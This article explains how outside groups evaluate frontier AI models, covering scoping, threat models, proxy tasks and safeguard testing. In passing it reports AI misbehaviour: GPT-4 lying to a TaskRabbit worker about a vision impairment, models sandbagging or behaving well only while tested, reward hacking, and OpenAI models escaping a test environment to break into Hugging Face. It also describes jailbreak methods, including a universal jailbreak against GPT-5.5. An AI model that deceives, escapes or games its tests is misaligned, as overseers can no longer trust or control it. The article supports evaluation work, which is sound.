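# External evaluation of AI systems: how its methods developed and which practices are routine

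## What an external evaluation is and how the practice began

External evaluation is the testing of an AI model, or of the product around it, by people who do not work for the developer, the company that trained the model. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. External evaluators, who often work in the last weeks before a model's release, test whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might act against the wishes of the people who run it. They report to the developer and, as far as their contract allows, to the public.

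Outside evaluators are useful because a developer decides whether its own model is safe enough to sell, and it loses revenue if it decides the model isn't. But the model is on the developer's computers, so outside evaluators see only what the developer agrees to show them.

### One imagined release

Suppose a developer has trained a model that answers science questions and can work as an agent, carrying out long tasks on a computer by itself. The developer plans to release the model in six weeks and wants to tell the public that it gives a beginner no serious help in making a dangerous virus, and that staff monitor everything it does inside the company.

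The developer's own safety team tests the model first. It puts biology questions to a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in its development. The team reports the scores in the system card, a document the developer publishes on the model's capabilities, risks and tests (sometimes called a model card or model report). The team knows the model better than any outsider does, but it also has colleagues waiting for it to sign off.

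In an external evaluation, a separate biosecurity group would put its own questions to a late checkpoint through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The group has to settle its scope, meaning which claim it tests and what it leaves out. It also needs a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm, by which steps and with which resources. A beginner working alone and a trained team with a laboratory need different kinds of help, so a test built for one is of little use for assessing the other.

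Red teaming is more adversarial, with testers deliberately trying to make the system fail or misbehave, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as fiction to get the model to answer it. The 2023 US executive order on AI, as quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...".

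An assessor would judge whether the internal scores, the biosecurity group's results, the red team's findings and interviews with staff together support the claim about beginners. The assessor might also read the developer's risk report, a written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. An auditor would be better suited to check the claim about monitoring. This would require information that isn't public, so the auditor would ask the developer for a list of every internal system on which the model runs, then check the monitoring logs against a stated standard, such as the developer's own policy.

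Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the fullest set of definitions. For them evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that operate them, verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and assessment is the umbrella term for both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. They add that the frontier version requires deep access to non-public information, and that it does not yet exist in the full sense. (They do count one 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.)

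Other sources use these terms more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves "red teaming" for stress-testing protections and treats it as separate from third-party assessment. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also uses "red teaming" for experts probing what a model can do. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, uses "assessment" to cover replication of a developer's tests, independent testing and borrowed expertise, but not auditing. *FLARE-AI* (2026) is stricter and separates contracted "second parties" from independent third parties. By that definition, some of the groups that developers call third-party evaluators are second parties. The label on an evaluation is therefore weak evidence of what the evaluators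 did.

### Capability, safeguards and propensity

A capability test measures what a model can do. The AI Security Institute uses several kinds. Question sets are quick and cover many topics, and a second model marks the answers against experts' grading rubrics. Agent tasks take longer. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

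A model's score also depends on how it is tested. An agent works through a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that let it carry out a task (part of this is also called "scaffolding"). Evaluators also try to draw out the best performance, or the worst behaviour, that a model can produce. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look safer than it is. Even a high score can mislead if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it does not measure what its designers say it measures. For example, a quiz on pathogens may reflect general microbiology and reveal little about weapon-making. A model can also score well through reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut, such as altering the program that marks its work, without doing the intended task.

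Safeguards are the filters, monitors, refusals and other protections that a developer applies to a model or product. Testing them separately from capability takes some care. If the imagined model refuses every question about viruses, the biosecurity group learns that it refuses, but not what it would tell someone who got past the refusal. Evaluators therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, even harmful ones. OpenAI reports that its outside testers in biology and cybersecurity have tested models both with and without safeguards.

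Propensity is how a model tends to behave when it has the choice, such as whether it deceives its users or quietly works around its instructions. Testing propensity was a minor part of external evaluation in 2023. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Beth Barnes said the team behind the first outside tests of GPT-4 concentrated on capability, partly because alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend) was not yet good enough to keep a model safe. Brundage and colleagues found that by December 2025 capability tests were still dominant but propensity tests were increasingly common.

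Propensity is hard to test because the model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It can then behave well until the test ends, or sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose to hide its capabilities. Barnes described a model that professes love for humanity in answer to every prompt the testers try. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users will, and the model may have learned to give whatever answer gets it released. Evaluators can partly address this problem by reading the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has given some evaluators access to it for this purpose.

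For all three kinds of test, finding a failure is more informative than finding none, because a week without a successful attack may only show the limits of the attackers, while a single success proves that the system can be attacked. The AI Security Institute also does not treat independent evaluations as certifying that a system is safe, because it considers the science still too young.

### The evaluators

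The field is small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies what models can do autonomously. It is known for estimating a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, twelve in partnership with a developer. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement.

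Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals that nobody intended. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, produced the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI used as one of its outside measures for GPT-5. Irregular, a cybersecurity company, evaluated GPT-5's hacking ability. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Haize Labs, among others, specialise in breaking safeguards. Some evaluators have joined the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published AEF-1, a minimum standard for independence and access.

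Governments run their own evaluation teams. The British team began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It assesses the potential for misuse, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards, and it can use national-security information that private groups lack. The American team is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute.

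### Why outsiders, and on whose terms

Self-interest can bias a developer's evaluation of its own systems even if nobody lies. Brundage and colleagues describe developers that compete on speed and market position while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release, and safety teams under pressure to narrow a test or approve a model early. They also cite groupthink, in which a close team talks itself out of its doubts. Outsiders also bring knowledge that a software company may lack, such as expertise in virology. There is some evidence that outside evaluation helps, since the British and American institutes found problems before release that developers then fixed. The Frontier Model Forum responds that outside work can complement internal testing but cannot replace it, because internal teams know their systems far better. The two positions are compatible, and few evaluators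 claim to replace the developer's own staff.

External evaluators depend on the developer. Brundage and colleagues found that most have no more access than an ordinary customer. Others get more access through individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and the developer can influence when the test happens, what it covers and what is made public. Evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model before release, and sometimes have only days. OpenAI requires its assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and to submit publications for its approval, which it says is to protect confidential material and ensure accuracy. Developers can also ask for redaction, the removal of information from a report before publication.

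Money is a smaller part of the problem than it looks. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their results, and some decline. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but takes free model use from developers. A group that refused even that would still need permission to test an unreleased model. Evaluators can avoid asking permission by waiting for the public release, as METR did with the Chinese models, but their findings then come too late to affect the decision to release.

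### From GPT-4 to the developers' offices

OpenAI had used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and that August it began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023). One of the groups was a small project led by Barnes at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. The project later became METR. The team asked whether GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude could replicate autonomously, that is, copy itself to a new server and earn the money to pay for it, assuming that no human tried to stop it.

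The team would pick out the hardest steps, describe one to the model along with the available tools, watch it fail, and consider whether a slightly better tool would have let it succeed. The model had no web browser, so a person acted as one and clicked where the model said to click. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task), so staff sometimes chose the best of several outputs or corrected the model's mistakes by hand to see whether it would succeed without those flaws. In the episode that drew the most attention, GPT-4 enlisted a worker from the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment.

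The team published its first account in March 2023. In a later write-up, *ARC Evals new report*, it judged it highly unlikely that casual users could bring these versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to the replication threshold without fine-tuning. The pre-release tests had covered only early versions, and the team reported that the GPT-4 model OpenAI launched completed three more tasks than the early one. METR has since said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that none of this was an audit. The team worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right to publish its findings independently, and nobody had formally committed to considering them in the decision to release.

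Governments then began evaluating models. In its first year the British institute published results on four large language models and ran several pre-release tests. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after launch, and the two institutes began testing jointly. An international network of such institutes issued its mission statement on 21 November 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British and American bodies have both dropped "safety" from their names.

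Nine of METR's fifteen reports date from 2025, when METR also began publishing reviews of developers' own risk assessments. By then it was becoming clear that testing a finished product through an API reveals little about the months before release, when developers already use their strongest models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot on this internal use with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In March a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, count this as the first embedded evaluation of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded evaluation, outsiders work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

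That summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators employee-like access, while new laws and codes in Europe and Illinois were starting to make third-party involvement part of developers' duties. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less access than OpenAI's chief executive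 had promised.

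## Scoping an evaluation

Scoping an evaluation means choosing its question, system, date and exclusions before testing begins. Each choice limits what the result can support. The biosecurity group in the imagined release has a few weeks to check one claim, that the model gives a beginner no serious help in making a dangerous virus, but the claim is still too vague to test.

### From a decision to a test plan

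It helps to begin with the decision the result should inform. Here the developer has to decide whether to release the model in six weeks, and with which filters. The developer would change the release plan if beginners could finish a laboratory step with the model that they could not finish with a textbook. A slightly higher score on a microbiology quiz would not affect that plan, so the group can drop the quiz.

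The next step is to define the question. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks outside evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure before they run anything. It asks for a definition precise enough to score, a note of the aspects left out, and separate measurements where the thing being measured has several parts. For example, a group could define "serious help" as how many more beginners complete a given protocol with the model than without it, and measure this in an uplift study. Planning an experiment and rescuing one that has gone wrong are different skills, so the group would score them separately. The definition also limits what the group can conclude, because measuring help with protocols does not show whether the model helps with buying equipment.

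The group must also decide whether it is testing a model or a system. The model is the trained network, and the system is the product built around it, including its filters, search tools and stored documents. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a post from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes how the same fault can look different in each. A bare model that makes things up may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service bot may invent a refund policy. The institute wants evaluators to test a product as its users encounter it, with the same tools and filters in place. For the virus claim, the group probably needs to test both the model and the system, since refusals can hide a model's knowledge.

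Choosing which version of a model to test largely means choosing when to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* describes the trade-offs. Testing a snapshot from before the safety work can reveal the model's underlying risks while there is time to act on them, but the snapshot is awkward to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. Later changes can also make the findings obsolete. Only the released product has all its protections, including monitoring and action against abusive accounts, but by then the public also has access to it. Reviews of test design should happen even earlier, and the Frontier Model Forum considers them most valuable while the developer can still change the tests.

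An evaluation's exclusions can be large. The International Network's guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out agents, propensity, attacks on safeguards, expert assessment and uplift studies, and it gives no advice on interpreting results. An evaluator who followed it perfectly would have a sound score but no direct evidence for the claim about beginners and viruses, which concerns what people can do with the model's help. The guide states these limits and suggests combining several kinds of evaluation.

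### When time and money are short

Few evaluators have the resources to run every test they would like. The French institute INESIA published advice on this in 2026, which the British AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA advises evaluators to first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. They should then run light tests to look for a signal, investigate further where they find one, and report the limitations clearly. Singapore AISI similarly recommends starting with a small, focused sample of test cases before scaling up.

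Cost is a pressing concern when scoping agent tests. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The average run cost less than two dollars, but testing one frontier model on a single benchmark, GAIA, can cost $2,829.

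A light first test may find nothing because too little effort went into it. AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones, and some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A light test is therefore a reasonable way to look for problems, but it can't reliably rule them out. An evaluator who follows INESIA's advice can fairly give a topic lower priority after a first round that finds nothing, but shouldn't report that result as a finding of safety. The International Network considers it an open question whether versions of evaluations that use less compute count as good practice.

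Regulators face the same trade-off when they decide which evaluations to require. The cybersecurity company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, describes the paper's three-step framework for judging whether requiring a particular evaluation is proportionate to the burden on the developer, including compute, development effort and disruption.

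### Three ways to classify outside work

Between August 2025 and May 2026 developers published three classifications of what outsiders do, each sorted on a different principle.

The Frontier Model Forum sorts external evaluations by what they add to the developer's own work. One type, confirmation, checks work the developer has already done. An outsider may re-run a test, most often one whose result was surprising or close to a threshold (a capability level at which the developer's policy requires extra protections). An outsider may also review the design of the tests, or the whole argument from test results to the conclusion that the model is safe. Re-running a test may require a near-identical model and the exact prompts, which are often hard to get. A design review misses mistakes made while running the tests, and a review of the argument is unlikely to uncover a new attack.

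The Forum's second function, robustness, means testing safety claims with methods other than the developer's, including attacks on safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff the developer lacks, such as a biosecurity specialist to help design a test. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far below the thresholds, while a model near them might also need robustness work.

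In November 2025 OpenAI sorted external assessments by what the outsiders do. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's methods and results, as they did for OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss. In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgements in surveys. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a helpful-only model to a panel whose members devised their own biological scenarios from start to finish. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice scores are experts' estimates, so they are weaker evidence than an uplift study with actual novices.

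OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the third classification, which sorts evaluations by whether they test a capability, the strength of safeguards, or how models compare under equivalent conditions. These claims need different set-ups, including different harnesses. A fair comparison keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. This can hold back a model that would do better with other tools, so a good comparison may be a poor estimate of capability.

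The published definitions place common kinds of outside work as follows.

| Work | Frontier Model Forum: function | OpenAI, 2025: form | OpenAI, 2026: claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running the developer's tests | Confirmation | No category | Depends on the test |
| Reviewing the design of those tests | Confirmation | Methodology review | No category |
| Measuring hacking ability with the outsider's own tasks | Robustness | Independent evaluation | Capability |
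| METR's time-horizon measurement | Robustness | Independent evaluation | Comparison |
| Attacking safeguards | Robustness | Separate, as red teaming | Safeguard performance |
| Experts trying their own scenarios | Supplementation, arguably robustness | Expert probing | Capability |
| Testing for scheming | Robustness | Independent evaluation | Set aside |
| Auditing the company's practices | Outside its remit | No category | No category |

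The first two classifications mostly match. The main item missing from OpenAI's 2025 list is replication. Expert probing is the loosest match, because the Forum describes supplementation as having less to do with evaluating safety claims, whereas OpenAI used its panel to stress-test a claim about novices.

The 2026 classification covers only tests, so it excludes reviews of the developer's reasoning. It also leaves out propensity. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it does not try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, partly because nobody yet understands well how the harness affects such tests. This is a sizeable gap, since evaluators such as Apollo Research specialise in evaluating misalignment. None of the three schemes covers assessments of a whole company or sorts evaluations by the decision they inform, although INESIA recommends that evaluators identify that decision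 first.

### A true result with a wider reading

Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. An evaluator who has two days collects 500 harmful requests, words each one plainly and submits it once. The model refuses 495, and the evaluator accurately reports that it refused 99% of harmful requests. A customer wrongly concludes from this that the safeguards are 99% effective against hackers, even though the evaluator didn't test disguised or repeated requests.

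The evaluator tried each request once, in plain words, as someone with no particular skill would. A skilled attacker rewords the request and tries again. If one way of phrasing requests gets past the safeguards on every topic, that attacker can obtain nearly everything on the list from a model that scored 99%. Both results would be correct because they measure different things. The score would have been harder to misread if it had been reported as "refused 99% of plainly worded requests, each tried once".

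OpenAI reports that AISI's expert red team found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that defeats safeguards across many requests. It drew forbidden cyber content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied, even in exchanges of many turns. The team had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the pattern in place from one turn to the next. OpenAI concluded that the test should match the adversary, since a weaker attack might support only a narrower claim about simple prompting. It also warned that evaluators overstate the danger if they give the attack a bigger budget than any realistic attacker would have.

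### How OpenAI designed its external red teaming

OpenAI's 2024 white paper on external red teaming, by Lama Ahmad and three colleagues, describes in unusual detail how a developer scoped outside work in the early years. OpenAI's internal teams generally chose the first areas to test, ideally with a hypothesis for each about who might be harmed, and by whom or what. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. It chose testers based on these areas, and also considered their professions, languages, locations and other characteristics.

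After choosing the model version, OpenAI wrote the instructions. Testers looking for unknown risks were often free to explore, while more structured campaigns could have fixed topics and threat models. Testers could work through an API, which let them send prompts with code; the consumer product, which came closest to ordinary use; or a special feedback platform, which could show several answers side by side. They usually recorded the prompt, the output, the type of problem, and a severity rating with their reasons for it.

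OpenAI then compared the findings with its policies and turned some of them into automated tests, which widened the scope of its later internal testing. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 by outsiders had exposed gaps around misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. Staff had GPT-4 generate more prompts from the testers' originals, then checked whether the system refused the forbidden requests or rewrote them sufficiently.

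Much of this design is now out of date. The white paper listed independent assessment as one purpose of red teaming, but OpenAI has since separated the two. Recording a prompt and its answer suits a chatbot better than an agent that works through hundreds of steps. The white paper anticipated that documentation would have to change, and OpenAI now wants reports to describe the tools, the harness, the number of attempts and the cost. In 2024 OpenAI treated disclosure of the scope as optional for developers, but by 2026 it recommended that every third-party report state the kind of claim being tested.

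### Who should set the scope

There are practical reasons for the developer to set the scope. Its staff have seen the early results and know how they built the model, which is why the white paper left the first choice of topics to them. Outsiders with two weeks could easily spend one week rediscovering a known weakness, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests giving testers a list of known vulnerabilities to prevent this. The developer also knows which decision is pending. Some questions require computing power that few outsiders have, and a narrow scope limits how much confidential information the developer shares.

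The case for letting the evaluator set the scope starts with the developer's conflict of interest. A developer can get a favourable report without interfering with the results by commissioning a test it expects to pass. Even an honest developer will leave a danger out of the scope if its threat model omits it. Red teaming of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice, which is the sort of fault that a list of known risks tends to miss.

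Evaluators have biases too. A group that has spent years building tests for one danger is likely to think that danger is important. The Forum also warns that outsiders' methods vary in quality, and the white paper adds that red teamers often have research interests that benefit from early access to a model.

In robustness work, the Forum lets outside evaluators choose their methods, but developers still decide when to involve them and how deeply, which limits this freedom. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI supplied the queries and AISI devised the attack. AISI's freedom to design the attack led to the finding, but the test would have been less useful if the weakness had lain outside OpenAI's queries.

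A sensible division of work would let the developer state the claim, since the developer will publish it and rely on it. The evaluator would choose the method, add at least one question of its own and report what the test left out. A developer could still pick an easy claim, but readers could see that it had. Someone would also have to decide how bad a result must be before it counts against release. The white paper concluded that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and accountability for the risks that testers discover.

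## Threat models and the tests built on them

An evaluator can defend a threshold only by explaining how a model with that much skill would lead to harm. This explanation is called a threat model. The biosecurity group in the imagined release needs a threat model before it can say how many beginners would have to succeed for the developer to hold the model back.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies an actor, the actor's aim, the steps the actor must complete, the resources available and the harm that follows. For the virus claim, the actor is a beginner working alone who wants to cause an outbreak. The steps run from planning to release, the resources are a small budget and a few months, and the harm is the number of people who fall ill. If the actor is a trained team, the evaluators can stop testing textbook knowledge, because the team already has it.

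Published definitions of threat models differ. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) specifies a threat actor, a "harm vector" (the method of attack) and a target. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses "threat model" for the broad category, such as amateurs building attack tools, and "risk scenario" for one that also specifies a kind of target and a time frame. The term also has an older meaning in cybersecurity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that threat modelling there means identifying threats to a system, whereas in AI risk management it sometimes means identifying threats that the system poses to society.

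The actor in a threat model can be the AI model itself. When evaluators worry that a model will act against its developer, METR's analysis of means, motive and opportunity serves as the threat model.

### From a feared harm to a conclusion

Gekker and colleagues at the cybersecurity company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) work through a case in which an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. The official is concerned only with the coming year, one jurisdiction, and insiders who work at the infrastructure. Because insiders know the target, the evaluators can drop tests of researching it from outside. They focus on whether the model can help an insider move from one machine to others on the network, and they set the threshold at doing so without being detected by standard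 security products.

According to Gekker and colleagues, a good threshold is convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat model, and clear enough that experts will agree on whether a model has crossed it. They want any dispute about the threshold to happen during test design, because a dispute after the results are in does far more damage.

The reasoning then goes from the feared harm to the hardest step in causing it, to a proxy task (a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one), to a threshold, and to a conclusion about risk. The reasoning can go wrong at any of these points.

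The list of harms that evaluators test for may be incomplete. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that concluding a system is safe assumes evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm. They think this may be achievable for misuse by people, with enough help from specialists, but much harder for an AI system acting alone, which may notice routes that no human has. As a shortcut, Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest scenarios, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This works only if what is easy for people is also easy for models.

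Evaluators may also choose the wrong step to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* gives the example of experts who agree that thinking up a new biological threat is a bottleneck for attackers. A model that fails a test of that step may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. An attacker might also combine two models that each fail the test alone.

A low score on a proxy task is reassuring only if anyone capable of the real task could also do the proxy. If there is another way to reach the same end, the low score is weak evidence of safety. A high score is even harder to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous.

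Making a proxy task more realistic can create new problems. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which the model must find a flaw in some code. If the flaw is already documented online, the model may look it up, and the test then doesn't measure its ability to discover new ones. Evaluators can prevent this by cutting off internet access, which a real attacker would have, but then the test no longer measures what such an attacker could do.

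The threshold is often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' published safety policies for SaferAI, a French non-profit. Eight scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) places the threshold where access to a model would significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. This definition is more precise, but it requires the threshold to move as the tools and society's defences change.

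In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart write that safety arguments often assume a model cannot cause harm with a capability it does not show in tests. These arguments also assume that evaluators will see early signs of a dangerous capability before it arrives. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to predict how long that warning period would be, or whether there would be one.

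Goemans and colleagues recommend writing down "defeaters", the specific reasons why the evidence might not support a claim. Listing them in an external report lets a reader challenge one part of the evaluation, such as the choice of proxy task, without rejecting all of it.

### A four-step illustration

In an example with invented numbers, an attacker must complete four steps, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Multiplying them gives an overall chance of 0.01, or 1%.

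| Illustrative case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1% |
| First step doubled | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Third step raised to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Every step raised by half | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.75 | About 5% |

The third step matters most because it has the most room to improve. Doubling the chance of success at any one step doubles the total, but the chance at the first step can at most double, while the chance at the third could rise tenfold. As long as the third stays at 0.1, perfect help with every other step can't raise the total above 10%. An evaluator who can run only one test should therefore test the third step.

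In the last row, modest help at every step raises the total as much as a large improvement at the hardest step. A small study of the third step could easily miss the rise from 0.1 to 0.15, so it is risky to rely on that test alone.

Multiplying the figures is valid when each is the chance of completing a step *given* success at the earlier ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines its estimates this way. Evaluators who test each step separately, on different people, get an average for each step, and multiplying those averages assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose one attacker in ten is an expert who completes every step, and the other nine always fail at the third. The averages can match the table's first row, yet 10% of attackers succeed. Differences in skill make the steps dependent, and so can an AI model that is good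 at troubleshooting, since it would help with several of them. Dependence can also make the overall chance of success lower than the product, for instance if a clumsy second step alerts the defenders before the fourth.

The calculation also leaves out how many people attempt an attack. Murray and colleagues estimate risk from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage done. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. A model that only makes attempts cheaper can therefore add a lot of risk by leading to more of them, which is one reason to report the cost per success.

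### Testing one step or the whole scenario

The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers choose among tests that require different amounts of resources. The method that requires the least is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer may not need to test further. The comparison depends on the threat model behind the earlier judgement, and it becomes less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain in score may matter a lot.

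For a stronger model, developers test the bottlenecks. If experts believe that beginners are stopped mainly by a lack of practical laboratory skill, developers test whether the model can help beginners complete laboratory protocols. If the model overcomes every bottleneck they can identify, developers may need to simulate a large part of the scenario, for example with an uplift study in which novices attempt a safe version of the main sequence of steps. With a simulation, developers don't have to guess which step is hardest.

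Simulations can overstate the danger, because the organisers give participants a goal, a laboratory and materials, all of which a real attacker would have to find. They can also understate it, because a small trial may miss a real effect. The Forum considers simulations the most direct measure available but too expensive to run on every model, and suggests running them periodically and applying the results to similar models.

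Expert judgement is often needed, including to decide how much help to a novice is too much. The Forum describes using expert performance as the threshold, so that the bottleneck remains if novices with the model still do much worse than a PhD-level virologist. This assumes that people well below expert level don't pose an unacceptable risk. When there is little direct evidence, developers ask specialists for an opinion and add a safety margin.

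OpenAI's panel of biologists scored how much a model would help a novice. Each member devised their own scenario, so two who gave the same score may have had different threat models in mind. Murray and colleagues warn that when experts imagine different mechanisms, their combined estimates may not describe any coherent attack. Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving every expert the same actor, resources and steps, but they then lose the routes the experts would have thought of themselves.

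### How Google DeepMind derived tests from attacks

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published example of working from a threat model to a set of tests. It starts from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. From these and other records, it selects seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware, and breaks them down into the seven stages of a standard model that runs from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

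To find which stages of an attack take the most resources, ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and expenses needed to repeat thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. They assumed that a specialist of median skill at Google would do the work without AI tools. Any stage that needed at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck. Preparing the attack tools took about 36% of the resources on average, and reconnaissance about 19%.

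The team then selected 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tests from Pattern Labs, each aimed at one or more of the bottleneck skills. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11: both of the most basic tests, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 at medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. That total is long out of date, but the results by skill show why the attack stages were useful. The model succeeded 40% of the time on tests of avoiding detection and identification, but only about 6% on tests of exploiting software flaws. Much of the earlier evaluation work had focused on exploitation, so a conventional set of tests could have missed the model's strongest area.

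The method has weaknesses. All ten experts worked for Google, and at most two of them made the original estimates for any one attack. Cost is also an imperfect guide to difficulty, because an expensive stage can be almost certain to work and a cheap one very likely to fail. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate the chance of success at each step, which they consider easier to define and combine than a cost made up of time, money and knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to measure how much AI reduces an attacker's costs, but their main results are success rates on puzzles, and it takes judgement to infer from a solved puzzle that an attack would be cheaper.

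### Matching a safeguard test to the adversary

OpenAI's advice that a safeguard test should match the adversary applies to the number of attempts as well as to skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter stops each attempt with 99% probability, independently of the others. A tester who makes five attempts will find nothing 95% of the time, while an attacker who makes 100 will get through at least once 63% of the time. But if the developer closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker with a single account won't get to make 100 attempts, and a test with unlimited attempts would overstate the danger. To choose a sensible number of attempts, the evaluator needs to know who the attacker is and what else the developer does to stop them.

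Skilled attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum describes a range of adversaries, from people who rely on free tools and well-known tricks to people with the resources to remove a model's safety restrictions.

Beginners can use whatever experts have made public. If someone publishes a working attack a month after the test, a beginner no longer needs the skill to invent one, and a favourable result may no longer hold even though the model and its safeguards have not changed. The Forum suggests allowing a margin for better techniques, or treating results as valid for a limited time.

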